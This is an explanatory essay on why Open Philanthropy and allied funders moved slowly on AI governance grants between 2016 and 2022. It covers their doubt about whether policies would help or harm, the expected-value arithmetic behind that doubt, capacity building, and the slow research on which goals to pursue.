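# Why AI Governance Funders Waited for Strategic Clarity, 2016 to 2022, and What the Wait Cost

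## The funders, the period and the decision they faced

Private philanthropists began paying for work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the mid-2010s, years before most governments took an interest. The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation that made its first AI grant in 2015. It funded both technical research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend and work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Between about 2016 and 2022 its governance grants grew more slowly than it wanted, partly because, it said, it did not know which policies would help and which would do harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 governments suddenly treated AI as urgent and had to work with whatever people, institutions and ideas the field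 had ready.

### One couple's money

Most of Open Philanthropy's funds came from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple intend to give away most of their fortune and have a foundation, Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, wrote that he met them in 2011, when he was helping to run GiveWell, a charity he had co-founded to find where donations do the most good. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Tuna explained in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that she and her husband instead started a separate project with GiveWell. GiveWell recounts that the project later became independent under the name Open Philanthropy.

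Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to reflect its work for a wider set of donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, to causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. Between 2016 and 2022, outside donors played a minor part. Tuna recalled that the early team was mostly building up its ability to give away the couple's own resources.

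Open Philanthropy recommended grants more often than it paid them. Its staff investigated an opportunity and wrote a recommendation, and the money then usually came from a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which donors direct payments) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page lists other routes, including Good Ventures itself and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a type of nonprofit that American law allows to lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity. The legal structure therefore did not prevent it from funding political advocacy. Moskovitz and Tuna sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company that employed the staff, but Tuna has said that on AI she relied on the judgement of colleagues closer to the subject, whose urgency she did not at first fully share. This suggests that the caution over policy grants came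 mainly from the staff.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a small grant of $450,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford University, to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2020) records that the money went through an intermediary charity and that a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements.

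### What the funders meant by their terms

Luke Muehlhauser, the programme director for AI governance, gave the fullest definitions in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society, and he stressed that governments are only some of those institutions. An AI company's own rule about which tests a model must pass before release therefore counts as AI governance, just as a statute does.

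Muehlhauser cared about the subject mainly because of transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) had offered some tests for recognising it. One was whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The system need not resemble a human mind. Muehlhauser's example was quite narrow software that automates parts of American and Russian nuclear command and so causes an accidental war. Karnofsky thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%. He called that estimate moderately robust, and said he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

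Funders have to choose intermediate goals that they trust will improve the outcome of transformative AI, because they cannot fund a good outcome directly. One such goal is tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. Muehlhauser asked whether it would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving the lead in AI to states with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, and this doubt counted against a grant more heavily than the ordinary risk of failure.

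Strategic clarity means knowing which intermediate goals are worth pursuing with enough confidence to spend heavily on them. It comes in degrees. By 2020 Muehlhauser was confident enough to fund research and advocacy on one goal, better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems (strong grounds for believing that a system will do what it should). But he had no concrete list of such goals, because his expectations about their long-run effects kept changing as he learned more.

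The last term, capacity, means trained people, institutions, relationships and draft policies that someone can use when a decision comes up. The story that opens Muehlhauser's account illustrates it well, though he told it only to show how much technology governance can achieve. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two American foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter, a physicist and defence expert, and his co-authors wrote a report on the danger of loose Soviet warheads, and the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with the senators' aides and drafted a bill. The resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The foundations could not have organised that expertise in the week the senators needed it. Open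 Philanthropy paid for capacity too. In 2019 it funded the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and some time after the grant of May 2020 it recommended a further $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI to do research and bring new people into the field.

### The stance of 2016

When Open Philanthropy first looked into AI risk, there was very little to fund. Its brief early survey of the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found two specialist institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, a couple of newer groups, and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers.

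In 2016, Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later post that shares its main title with the survey, Karnofsky called this a larger "bet" than the organisation was placing on any other cause that year. The bet was of senior staff time, which he regarded as scarcer than money, and he was unsure of finding large grants to make in 2016. He normally preferred causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could assess quickly, and AI had few. He went ahead because he thought a year of senior attention would leave the organisation better placed to find good grants later.

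Karnofsky argued for acting so early because he thought philanthropy was good at supporting fields and institutions steadily over many years, backing groups for their leadership and mission without expecting immediate results. Open Philanthropy already worked this way on immigration policy and macroeconomic policy. In AI, even early projects that proved useless would have the added benefit of increasing the number of people thinking about the risks. Karnofsky mainly had technical people in mind. He wrote of adding people "with strong relevant technical backgrounds" and proposed fellowships for people who both knew AI research deeply and understood the risks. The plan did not yet include building a supply of officials, legislative aides and lawyers.

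He was wary about policy. He feared that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated press coverage and then to regulation before anyone knew what to regulate, and that researchers who opposed the regulation would turn against the whole subject of risk. He thought regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing useful systems that posed few dangers or by pushing research underground or abroad. He also expected that if he paid people to think about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as they could.

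The same reasoning led him toward one kind of policy grant. AI risk had already attracted attention, some of it exaggerated, so he thought premature regulation was "already a live risk" whatever Open Philanthropy did. He therefore wanted to support institutions that could analyse in public whether and when governments should intervene, even if they concluded that governments should not do so for the foreseeable future. From the start, then, the worry about raising the alarm did not apply to careful policy analysis.

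Karnofsky's working principles included taking a great deal of advice before committing to major grants, relying on people with technical expertise, and preferring work that would be useful in many possible futures to work that depends on a precise forecast. By the time of the announcement, he and his colleagues had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside their own circle and held 25, which left them slightly more confident. A few prominent researchers whom they expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, which makes the result somewhat less encouraging. Karnofsky described no comparable round of talks with legislators or regulators.

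Karnofsky closed with his reservations. His estimate of when transformative AI might arrive was debatable, and Open Philanthropy might be in an echo chamber of like-minded advisers. The AI companies might deal with the risks themselves and make its work superfluous, or preventing catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy. Planning for a technology so far off might be futile, and talk of danger might bring on bad regulation. He did not list the opposite error, that governments might turn to AI and find few people and few worked-out proposals to help them, and this omission matters for what came after. He had described the harm of moving too early in detail but hardly discussed the harm of moving too late. He did think field-building would prepare society in a general way, and in 2016 a sudden rush of political interest was hard to foresee.

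### From the first grant to the rush of 2023

In 2022, people in the field were still asking which policies they should want. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* approached 229 people for their knowledge of the subject that October and November, just before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. It named limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck, citing Muehlhauser's writing from 2020 and 2021 for the diagnosis.

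| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes its first AI grant, to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | Karnofsky defines transformative AI and announces that AI risk will be a major priority |
| 2020 | Muehlhauser publishes his account of the AI governance grants and the doubts behind them |
| 2021 | Muehlhauser returns to the lack of strategic clarity |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
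| 2023 | Governments take up AI policy in earnest |

### What "holding back" could mean

The criticism that funders held back can mean that they spent nothing on AI governance, that they spent less than they wanted to, or that they avoided funding particular policy goals. People easily confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is quite different.

The funders did spend money on AI governance during this period. Muehlhauser's 2020 list for Open Philanthropy contains 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance, starting with the one to the Future of Life Institute. He roughly estimated that 22 of them were more than 90% governance work. Seventeen of the 37 date from 2020, which suggests that activity was speeding up well before ChatGPT.

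The funders said they spent less than they wished, but they gave more than one reason. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early AI funding was "bottlenecked at first by both a lack of talent and strategic clarity". Muehlhauser had written in 2020 that annual spending on governance varied widely with staff time and the available opportunities. A shortage of grantmakers or of people to fund would have kept spending down even if Open Philanthropy had known exactly which laws it wanted. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024, and that staff time was still its main constraint. The slow growth of the early years is therefore,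 on its own, poor evidence of how much the doubts about policy mattered.

These doubts shaped which grants the funders made. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen wrote years later, explains that because so little was certain, they funded academic research, new institutions to study possible policies, and training. They gave grantees wide latitude and funded many who disagreed with one another. This is a funder's description of its own past, and it may make the period sound more deliberate than it felt, but it agrees with what Muehlhauser wrote at the time. His grants went to research on which goals to pursue, to field-building, and to advice for governments and companies, and he funded advocacy only for the few goals he already trusted. So the claim that funders avoided particular policy goals is largely right, with those few exceptions. They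 postponed heavy spending on specific policies until research or events showed which ones to support.

Tuna has publicly regretted one such delay. Her organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it chose to wait for more data, and she concluded that "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction." She was not speaking of AI governance, where the uncertainty was different. Everyone agreed that less lead in children's blood would be good, but Muehlhauser doubted whether tighter AI regulation would be good at all, and spending more on it would not have removed that doubt. Still, a funder can train people and build institutions before it has made up its mind about regulation, and both take years to mature. Karnofsky had allowed at least one chance in ten that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, so the years before then mattered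 for this preparation.

The wait therefore has to be judged separately on what Open Philanthropy knew when it was choosing its grants and on what happened when governments came looking for help.

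## How doubt about harm lowered the value of policy grants

Open Philanthropy made policy grants, like its other grants, only if it expected enough benefit per dollar. It had no rule against them, but a chance of doing harm lowered the expected benefit. Muehlhauser explained this reasoning in two footnotes to Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants, and said it was no different from normal cost-benefit analysis.

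### The calculation

A funder starts by estimating how likely a grant is to do good, to do nothing and to do harm, and how large the good or the harm would be. Multiplying the size of the good by its chance, and subtracting the harm multiplied by its chance, gives the expected benefit: the average result over many grants of the same kind. Dividing the grant's cost by the expected benefit gives the price of one unit of benefit, and the funder makes the grant if that price is low enough. In symbols:

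V = (p × B) − (q × H)

Make the grant if V is positive and C ÷ V ≤ K

Here p is the chance of benefit and B its size, q is the chance of harm and H its size, C is the cost, and K is the most the funder will pay for one unit of benefit. A higher funding bar means a lower K. The formula omits the chance that the grant does nothing because that outcome adds zero.

Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. He then described a grant with the same cost and chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. This risk halves the expected benefit to 20 units and doubles the cost of each unit to $50,000, even though success is still twice as likely as harm.

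His example did not include a funding bar. If, for illustration, the funder will pay at most $40,000 a unit, a $1 million grant must yield at least 25 units. With a possible harm of 100 units, each percentage point of risk takes one unit off the expected benefit of 40, so the grant falls below the bar once the chance of harm passes 15%. At 40% the expected benefit is zero, and above that the funder should keep the money even if it has no other use for it.

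The size of the possible harm matters as much as its likelihood. In the table, every grant costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Two of the grants use Muehlhauser's figures, and the others are invented variations.

| Grant | Possible harm | Expected benefit | Price per unit | With a $40,000 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's grant without harm | None | 40 units | $25,000 | Passes |
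| Muehlhauser's grant with harm | 20% chance of 100 units | 20 units | $50,000 | Fails |
| Invented: harm less likely | 15% chance of 100 units | 25 units | $40,000 | Just passes |
| Invented: harm half as large | 20% chance of 50 units | 30 units | About $33,000 | Passes |
| Invented: harm rare but very large | 2% chance of 1,000 units | 20 units | $50,000 | Fails |

If the chance of the rare, very large harm were 1% instead of 2%, the expected benefit would be 30 units and the grant would pass easily. Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% one when forecasting a law's effects over several decades, so the arithmetic cannot settle the decision in such cases.

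### Where the bar stood

Open Philanthropy had an explicit bar for grants that help people alive today. Alexander Berger explained its origin in 2019, in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. He started from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty. Its recipients had an income of about $290 a year, against more than $34,000 for the average American. Economists often assume, as a simplification, that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their well-being. On that assumption, $34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads, the incomes of about 106 recipients, so a dollar did roughly 100 times as much good for a very poor recipient as for an average American. A grant meant to raise American incomes therefore had to raise them by at least $100 for each dollar spent, which staff called the "100x bar".

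By 2019 GiveWell estimated that its best underfunded charities were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and Berger concluded that the bar was now closer to 1,000x. Few of Open Philanthropy's own policy and science grants could reach it. Staff had made rough estimates for 33 of the larger ones, worth $73 million together. All came out at 100x or better, but only eight reached 1,000x. Berger thought even these estimates were probably too optimistic, because programme officers had made them for grants they already wanted to recommend, and had often ignored diminishing returns or the possibility that the research behind a policy would not hold up. So a year before Muehlhauser published his footnotes, policy grants were already having trouble meeting a rising bar, even in fields such as criminal justice and housing, where staff felt surer of what they wanted.

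None of these figures applied directly to AI. Muehlhauser mentioned the 100x bar but wrote that Open Philanthropy was still thinking through the threshold for grants meant to benefit the far future. The bar also changed in areas that had one. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, was already reconsidering where to set it, and Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced a higher one for global health and well-being. The formula therefore shows that doubt lowered the value of AI policy grants, but not how many grants it stopped. Muehlhauser wrote only that sign uncertainty lowered the expected value of a goal "often enough for us to not prioritize that goal". With no settled threshold and only guesses at the chances of benefit and harm, staff relied mostly on judgement and used the arithmetic to help check it.

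### Two goals with arguments on both sides

Muehlhauser gave two examples of goals that he could not say would do more good than harm. One was tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe. It might reduce catastrophic risk, but it would bind only developers within reach of American and European law, so it might instead let less careful countries take the lead. Which effect is larger depends on three things that grantmakers could only guess at in 2020: how far ahead the regulated countries are, how much the rules slow them down, and whether other governments copy the rules.

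His other example was speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, making it easier for countries to reach agreements that benefit everyone. But faster progress would also leave less time to develop, test and put in place the technical and political safeguards that transformative AI will need. Strict regulation would probably slow AI down, so someone who doesn't know whether slower AI is good or bad will find it hard to judge whether strict regulation is a good idea.

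Others in the small field shared the doubt. Flynn (2017), then managing the AI strategy programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that it was unclear whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, and whether the law should hold developers strictly liable for accidents (liable even when they were not careless). He reported a wide consensus that, apart from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to propose concrete policy prematurely. Flynn was giving his personal opinion, and has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.

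A weakness in this reasoning is that the goals are so broad. "Tighter regulation" covers both requiring companies to get a licence before training a model and requiring them to report serious accidents afterwards. Licensing could plausibly push development abroad, but a reporting duty seems unlikely to, because it would place little burden on developers. Doubt about regulation as a whole is therefore much weaker evidence against reporting than against licensing, and a funder who considers only the broad question may pass over narrow measures whose net effect is easier to judge.

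But Muehlhauser accepted some uncertainty. He listed examples of AI governance work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, though each probably by only a very small amount and "typically with some remaining sign uncertainty". In his worked example, the grant with a 20% chance of harm still does good on average, but it is the worse choice because the money could do more good elsewhere.

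### Why failure costs less than harm

This caution seems odd in a funder that prided itself on taking risks. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes produce most of philanthropy's results, as they do in venture capital. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising because each prevents 500 deaths on average.

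If the riskier grant in his example also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, it would prevent only 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe grant. The original grant's 90% chance of failure did not count against it, because a failure loses only the money and one large success makes up for many failures. Harm does count against a grant, because the deaths it causes offset the deaths that successes prevent.

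The comparison with venture capital fails here. An investor who backs a bad company loses only the stake, whereas a philanthropist who helps pass a bad law may do damage far larger than the grant, and other people bear it. Karnofsky advised grantmakers to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to let the worst case determine how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. He also admitted that he had chosen his historical examples of "hits" for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. They included the research behind the Green Revolution in agriculture and the funding of the American conservative legal movement, which many Americans would say did great harm.

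The same essay encouraged Open Philanthropy to seek influence over policy. Karnofsky expected many hits to come from changing social norms or the opinions of important decision-makers, and he did not want staff to avoid controversy. The later caution is more consistent with this advice than it seems. Controversy keeps other funders away, which makes a good cause cheaper to help, but a funder has to hold a position before it can back an unpopular one, and the staff had not yet formed a position on most AI policy questions.

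### Harms as extreme as the successes

Muehlhauser referred his readers to *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea 2020), a philosophical paper about effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to it. Effective altruists commonly believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. *Counterproductive Altruism* argues that the usual reasons for this belief also suggest that a few well-meant projects do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures. If so, the rare but very large harm in the table above is a realistic possibility, and a grantmaker who considers only likely outcomes will miss it.

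One of their arguments is that someone who takes on a great goal may keep out a more competent person who would have achieved it, and the loss is then as large as the success would have been. In AI policy, for example, a mediocre institute that became the accepted voice on AI safety in Washington or Brussels could stop a better one from forming.

Another argument is that a charitable project's effect is usually the product of many independent factors, and such products vary enormously. This is less persuasive as an argument about harm, because multiplying positive numbers never produces a negative one. The chance of a negative effect needs a separate argument, such as the worry that AI regulation could let less careful countries take the lead.

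Kokotajlo and Oprea concluded that one should judge a class of projects by its worst members as well as its best, because a class could do harm overall even if almost every project in it did good. A funder of AI advocacy could then take little reassurance from a short record of harmless grants. They also concluded that if some people's projects are likely to do immense harm, preventing those projects is one of the best things anyone else can do. This conclusion favours action, because a funder who takes it seriously has a reason to prepare to oppose bad AI policies. Preparing requires people who understand legislation and know the legislators.

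### What others do while a funder waits

In Muehlhauser's example, a grant with no impact scores zero, which stands for the world as it would have gone without the grant. But in that world companies are lobbying, armies are buying AI systems and governments are publishing strategies. The commenter klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of Washington, made this objection in a 2017 reply to Flynn's post, pointing to China's new national AI strategy and an AI programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the people who thought carefully about AI stayed silent, klevanoff argued, others would write the policy, and "it will mean the implementation of less considered policy". Those who arrived early would also shape how officials saw the subject, for example as a matter of safety or military advantage, and would keep some of that influence later.

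The formula can take this into account if the grantmaker measures benefit and harm against what would otherwise happen. Take the grant with a 20% chance of harm, and suppose that in the 40% of cases where the grantee fails to win the policy, its presence prevents a worse law, which is worth 25 units of good. This adds 10 units to the expected benefit and lowers the price per unit from $50,000 to about $33,000, which comfortably meets the illustrative bar. Karnofsky reasoned this way in 2016, when he favoured funding careful policy analysis because premature regulation was a risk whatever his organisation did.

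But a funder who does not know which policies are good cannot be sure that its grantees' policies are better than their rivals'. klevanoff assumed that people who cared more about rigour and human welfare would do better on average. That is plausible, but careful people had thought hard about whether AI regulation would do more good than harm and remained divided, so their advantage on these questions may be small. The case for having informed people present to spot an obviously bad proposal is stronger than the case for pressing a particular alternative.

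Whether a harm can be undone also matters. Flynn argued that early choices are hard to reverse, since a group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to pass its opposite, and an arms race is far easier to start than to stop. The commenter klevanoff answered that people can learn from a reversible mistake made early with little harm, whereas the same mistake could do much more damage later, but conceded that people may not know in advance which mistakes are reversible.

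In the formula, a reversible harm counts as a smaller one, and halving the harm is enough to raise the value of Muehlhauser's grant above the illustrative bar. The formula therefore favours measures such as a voluntary standard or a law with an expiry date over those such as a national crash programme, which rival countries would probably answer with programmes of their own.

The formula also leaves out timing, although a funder can choose between a grant now and a similar grant later, when it may know more. Suppose it could learn, before paying, whether Muehlhauser's grant fell within the harmful 20%. It would pay only in the other cases, where the chance of success is one in two, so each $1 million would buy 50 units at $20,000 each, down from $50,000. That large saving explains why research into whether policies help or harm looked so worthwhile. The saving depends on the research giving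 an answer and on the opportunity still being there afterwards, and neither was certain. The field was still short of clarity in late 2022, when *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went out to its experts, and a bill in Congress can pass or fail before the research is finished.

### Whether building capacity was a safe purchase

Funders usually responded to these doubts by supporting work that committed nobody to a particular policy. Muehlhauser described much of Open Philanthropy's work as building assets for the field, including trained people, institutions, professional networks and methods of credentialing. Flynn similarly advised individuals to build up their skills, seek positions of influence, particularly in the US federal government, and be ready to move quickly once the strategic picture became clearer. He thought there might be only a very brief period in which the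 world would need many such people at short notice.

Some people within effective altruism objected that funding capacity, such as policy fellowships, put people into positions of power who had no policy to advance and did not seem to have noticed. Someone with influence but no settled aim will still act, probably on whatever the movement's admired figures favour at the time. A movement that gains recruits and money faster than it learns how to use them amplifies its leaders' mistakes as well as their successes. Concern about AI risk had helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and the critics could not tell whether this had made the world safer. By this argument, building capacity could do more harm than good or the reverse, so funders should weigh the possible harm of a policy fellowship as they would that of a campaign.

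Political work can also tempt advocates to exaggerate, and some in the field feared it could make the people who did it less honest. Even the modest aim of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support, though some sceptics expected it to make little difference rather than do harm.

The reply was that people would first get into useful positions, and that they or colleagues who studied the question full time would work out the policies later. Critics found this plan more acceptable when the people involved knew they were following it and said so openly.

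The strength of the reply depends on how likely those people are to know more when they have to act. Muehlhauser's figures can illustrate this as well. Suppose a grant places someone in government who will later push a policy with a 40% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing harm. If that person learns in time whether the policy is harmful, and drops it if so, the grant is worth 40 units. If not, it is worth 20. At $40,000 a unit, the grant passes if the chance of learning in time is at least one in four. A grant to campaign for the same policy today offers no chance to learn first whether the policy is harmful.

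One in four seems a fairly low threshold. An official deciding on a draft bill faces a much narrower question than whether regulation is good, and has years of extra evidence about how AI turned out. The worry about deference remains, and it applies most to people whom one movement recruits and advises. It applies less to specialists from outside that movement, and Open Philanthropy's habit of funding people who disagreed with one another gave some protection. Doubt about harm was therefore a much weaker reason to hold back on training people and building institutions than on campaigning for particular AI laws.

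## The research meant to show which goals were worth pursuing

A funder who can find out whether a policy is harmful before paying for it gets far more good from each dollar. Open Philanthropy therefore put research on goals ahead of spending on most of them, a plan that depended on getting answers in time. By 2021 the research had produced few. When Open Philanthropy later explained why it was expanding its work on AI, it did not cite better answers as a reason.

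### What the research was for

In 2020 Muehlhauser put research first among the kinds of AI governance work that Open Philanthropy funded. The research was meant to show how AI might develop, which abilities could make it transformative, and which intermediate goals would do good if achieved. He named GovAI as a grantee for this work. Other grants supported particular scholars, such as Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI. Some grants were very small, such as the $50,000 that Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) records for a research group of that name to work on strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI. Staff also did some of the research themselves, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy published several reports on the chance of transformative AI within the next couple of decades, which it considered relevant to its future funding.

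Each answer was supposed to change what funders did. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022), an overview of the field, gave examples. If transformative AI is close, slowly training many experts looks less promising, and if it is very far off, the whole subject probably deserves less money. If most of the danger comes from AI agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend, governance should concentrate on influencing whoever builds such agents first. If progress comes in sudden jumps, only a few companies or states are likely to matter, and most of the value lies in influencing them.

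### Muehlhauser's report of 2021

Muehlhauser (2021) described how the research was going in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, several months after his public account of the grants. He was writing for people who already accepted or knew about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, and he gave his own opinions, not his employer's. He wrote that money was moving more slowly than he wished, partly because too few people shared the programme's concerns and partly because there was doubt about which goals to pursue.

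He had spent hundreds of hours over the previous few years discussing possible goals with other "veterans" of the field, and reported "very little consensus" on which were good to pursue. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) less likely. They disagreed on whether anyone could reliably give human values to a system with broadly superhuman abilities built with methods like today's, and on how AI was most likely to lead to a catastrophe or to an extremely good outcome.

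Disagreement about whether existing methods can produce a safe system affects almost every policy. People who think these methods can work may want careful companies to build such a system quickly, before careless ones do, while people who think they can't will see the same companies as a danger and want more time. The two groups may agree on every fact about a proposed law and still disagree on whether it would help.

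Muehlhauser thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, and suggested this was partly because the field had more veterans and so more opinions. He relied on private conversations and published no count of who believed what. But he wanted to spend more, which gave him reason to notice any agreement, so his report that he found little deserves some weight.

He explained in a note that Open Philanthropy could be clear enough about a goal to spend heavily on it without expert consensus. He treated the disagreement among experts as evidence that the questions were hard to settle with the facts available. He wrote that he expected some disagreement on any problem that requires forecasts decades ahead, which it is not clear anyone can make. But agreement, or at least clarity, seemed to him harder to reach in AI governance than in preparing for pandemics, the other large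 risk Open Philanthropy worked on.

Muehlhauser found it difficult to define useful projects for researchers outside the small circle of longtermists, though hiring more of them was the obvious remedy. In a minority of cases the research might spread dangerous information. More often the problem was that people approach a question according to the outcome they care about. Hypothetically, an economist asked whether the United States should restrict exports of advanced chips would probably study prices, jobs and trade. A longtermist would want to know whether the restrictions make a reckless race to build transformative AI more likely twenty years later. A funder could spell this out in the contract only if it already knew which links between chips and catastrophe mattered, and that was much of what it wanted to learn.

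He did name some research that had taught him a good deal:

- reports by Open Philanthropy staff on when transformative AI might arrive and whether AI could cause explosive economic growth
- OpenAI's papers on the growth of computing power in AI and on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data
- CSET's studies of the supply chain for semiconductors, the chips on which AI runs, and of policies to secure it
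- *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a future economy of machine minds

He judged that recent work had added a little clarity, but not enough to show which goals were robustly good, because the answer depends on many factors and researchers had studied only a few in depth. Most of the work on his list concerns how fast AI may advance and what it needs to do so, with much less on what a particular law would do. The forecasts also had critics, one of whom argued that Open Philanthropy's best-known report on timelines, which used comparisons with biological brains, simplified the problem with implausible assumptions and was useful only as a toy model.

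The semiconductor studies suggest that outsiders could contribute more than the rest of his account implies. A commenter on Clarke's overview noted that very few people at CSET approached AI from a longtermist perspective, yet Muehlhauser counted CSET's work among the most informative of the period. A specialist can work out which companies can make advanced chips, and with whose machines, without any view about the far future. Outsiders were much less able to judge whether a goal would be good overall, which was the judgement Open Philanthropy lacked.

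Muehlhauser's advice to people who wanted to do such research shows that producing more of it would be slow. He thought that in most cases they should first study many subjects, discuss them in depth with veterans, and work in an important government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise, they could answer narrow questions set by someone who already had that experience. He also guessed that an "AI crunch time", the years in which people would make the most important decisions, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century. A newcomer who began such preparation in 2021 might therefore still have been preparing in 2025. Muehlhauser saw this difficulty and advised people to gain credibility and useful jobs while the research went on, so that they could act once the picture was clearer. He expected clarity to come partly from research and partly "by just seeing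 how things play out in the world".

### A planner's objection

In a comment on the essay, a reader who had helped governments make long-term decisions said this picture sharply contradicted their own experience. Muehlhauser had warned that several people had tried to clarify the goals and found it very hard, but the reader thought that almost nobody had tried and that the work would be fairly easy.

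The commenter gave three reasons. First, published longtermist research contained impressive forecasts but few of the ordinary steps of planning, such as listing plausible goals, testing options against several possible futures, or running role-playing exercises for crises. Second, when the commenter asked people at GovAI, CSET and other institutes about gaps in the research, they said that nobody was working out policy goals and that this was a serious bottleneck. Third, the commenter had found good goals without much trouble. One was that the people with power over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions in a crisis, which led to specific proposals, such as clear lines of responsibility in armed forces that buy software.

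Muehlhauser agreed that there was little such research at any one time, but said that people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years. It had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean toward its conclusions. Even the commenter's goal lacked general support.

They seem to have meant different things by clarity. A government planner looks for measures that would help in most of the futures worth considering, and can find some quickly. Muehlhauser wanted goals important enough for a funder with a high bar to spend large sums on, which rules out harmless but minor improvements. His answer is still a weak defence of the way Open Philanthropy had organised the research. Anyone could at least criticise the commenter's proposals, but outsiders cannot correct or build on an argument that stays private, and newcomers cannot learn why the last attempt failed.

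### Attempts to map the disagreement

Over the next two years several people tried to set out the competing views in public. They disagreed about what research was supposed to achieve, which affects whether the research of those years counts as a failure. Clarke borrowed a distinction from Dafoe, whose 2020 essay described how AI governance research influences events. Under the "product model", research is valuable because it answers a question, as vaccine research does when it produces a vaccine. Under the "field-building model", it is valuable because the people who do it gain expertise, contacts and a reputation that others trust.

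The case for the field-building model is that nobody can write a workable plan for something like the international control of AI many years ahead, because it would depend on details of technology and diplomacy that do not yet exist. Someone who has tried will still be much better prepared when negotiations begin. On this view, studies that settled nothing could still have been worth funding. But the main measure of success is then the number of people trained, and Clarke guessed in January 2022 that only about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects.

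Clarke arranged the field's work in a sequence that starts with strategy research, which looks for the right high-level goals. Next comes tactics research, which looks for plans to reach them, then drafting precise proposals, then advocacy, and finally implementation by officials and companies. Open Philanthropy's plan to fund research first and goals afterwards roughly follows this order. Clarke did not think the later stages had to wait for the earlier ones. Advocates learn which official has authority over a decision and what that official cares about, and researchers need to know this too. People who practise on a policy of uncertain value also gain skills they would otherwise have to learn during a crisis. Clarke therefore favoured general measures that would help with many kinds of problem and specific ones that were obviously good, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, and warned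 against policies that could limit later policymakers' options.

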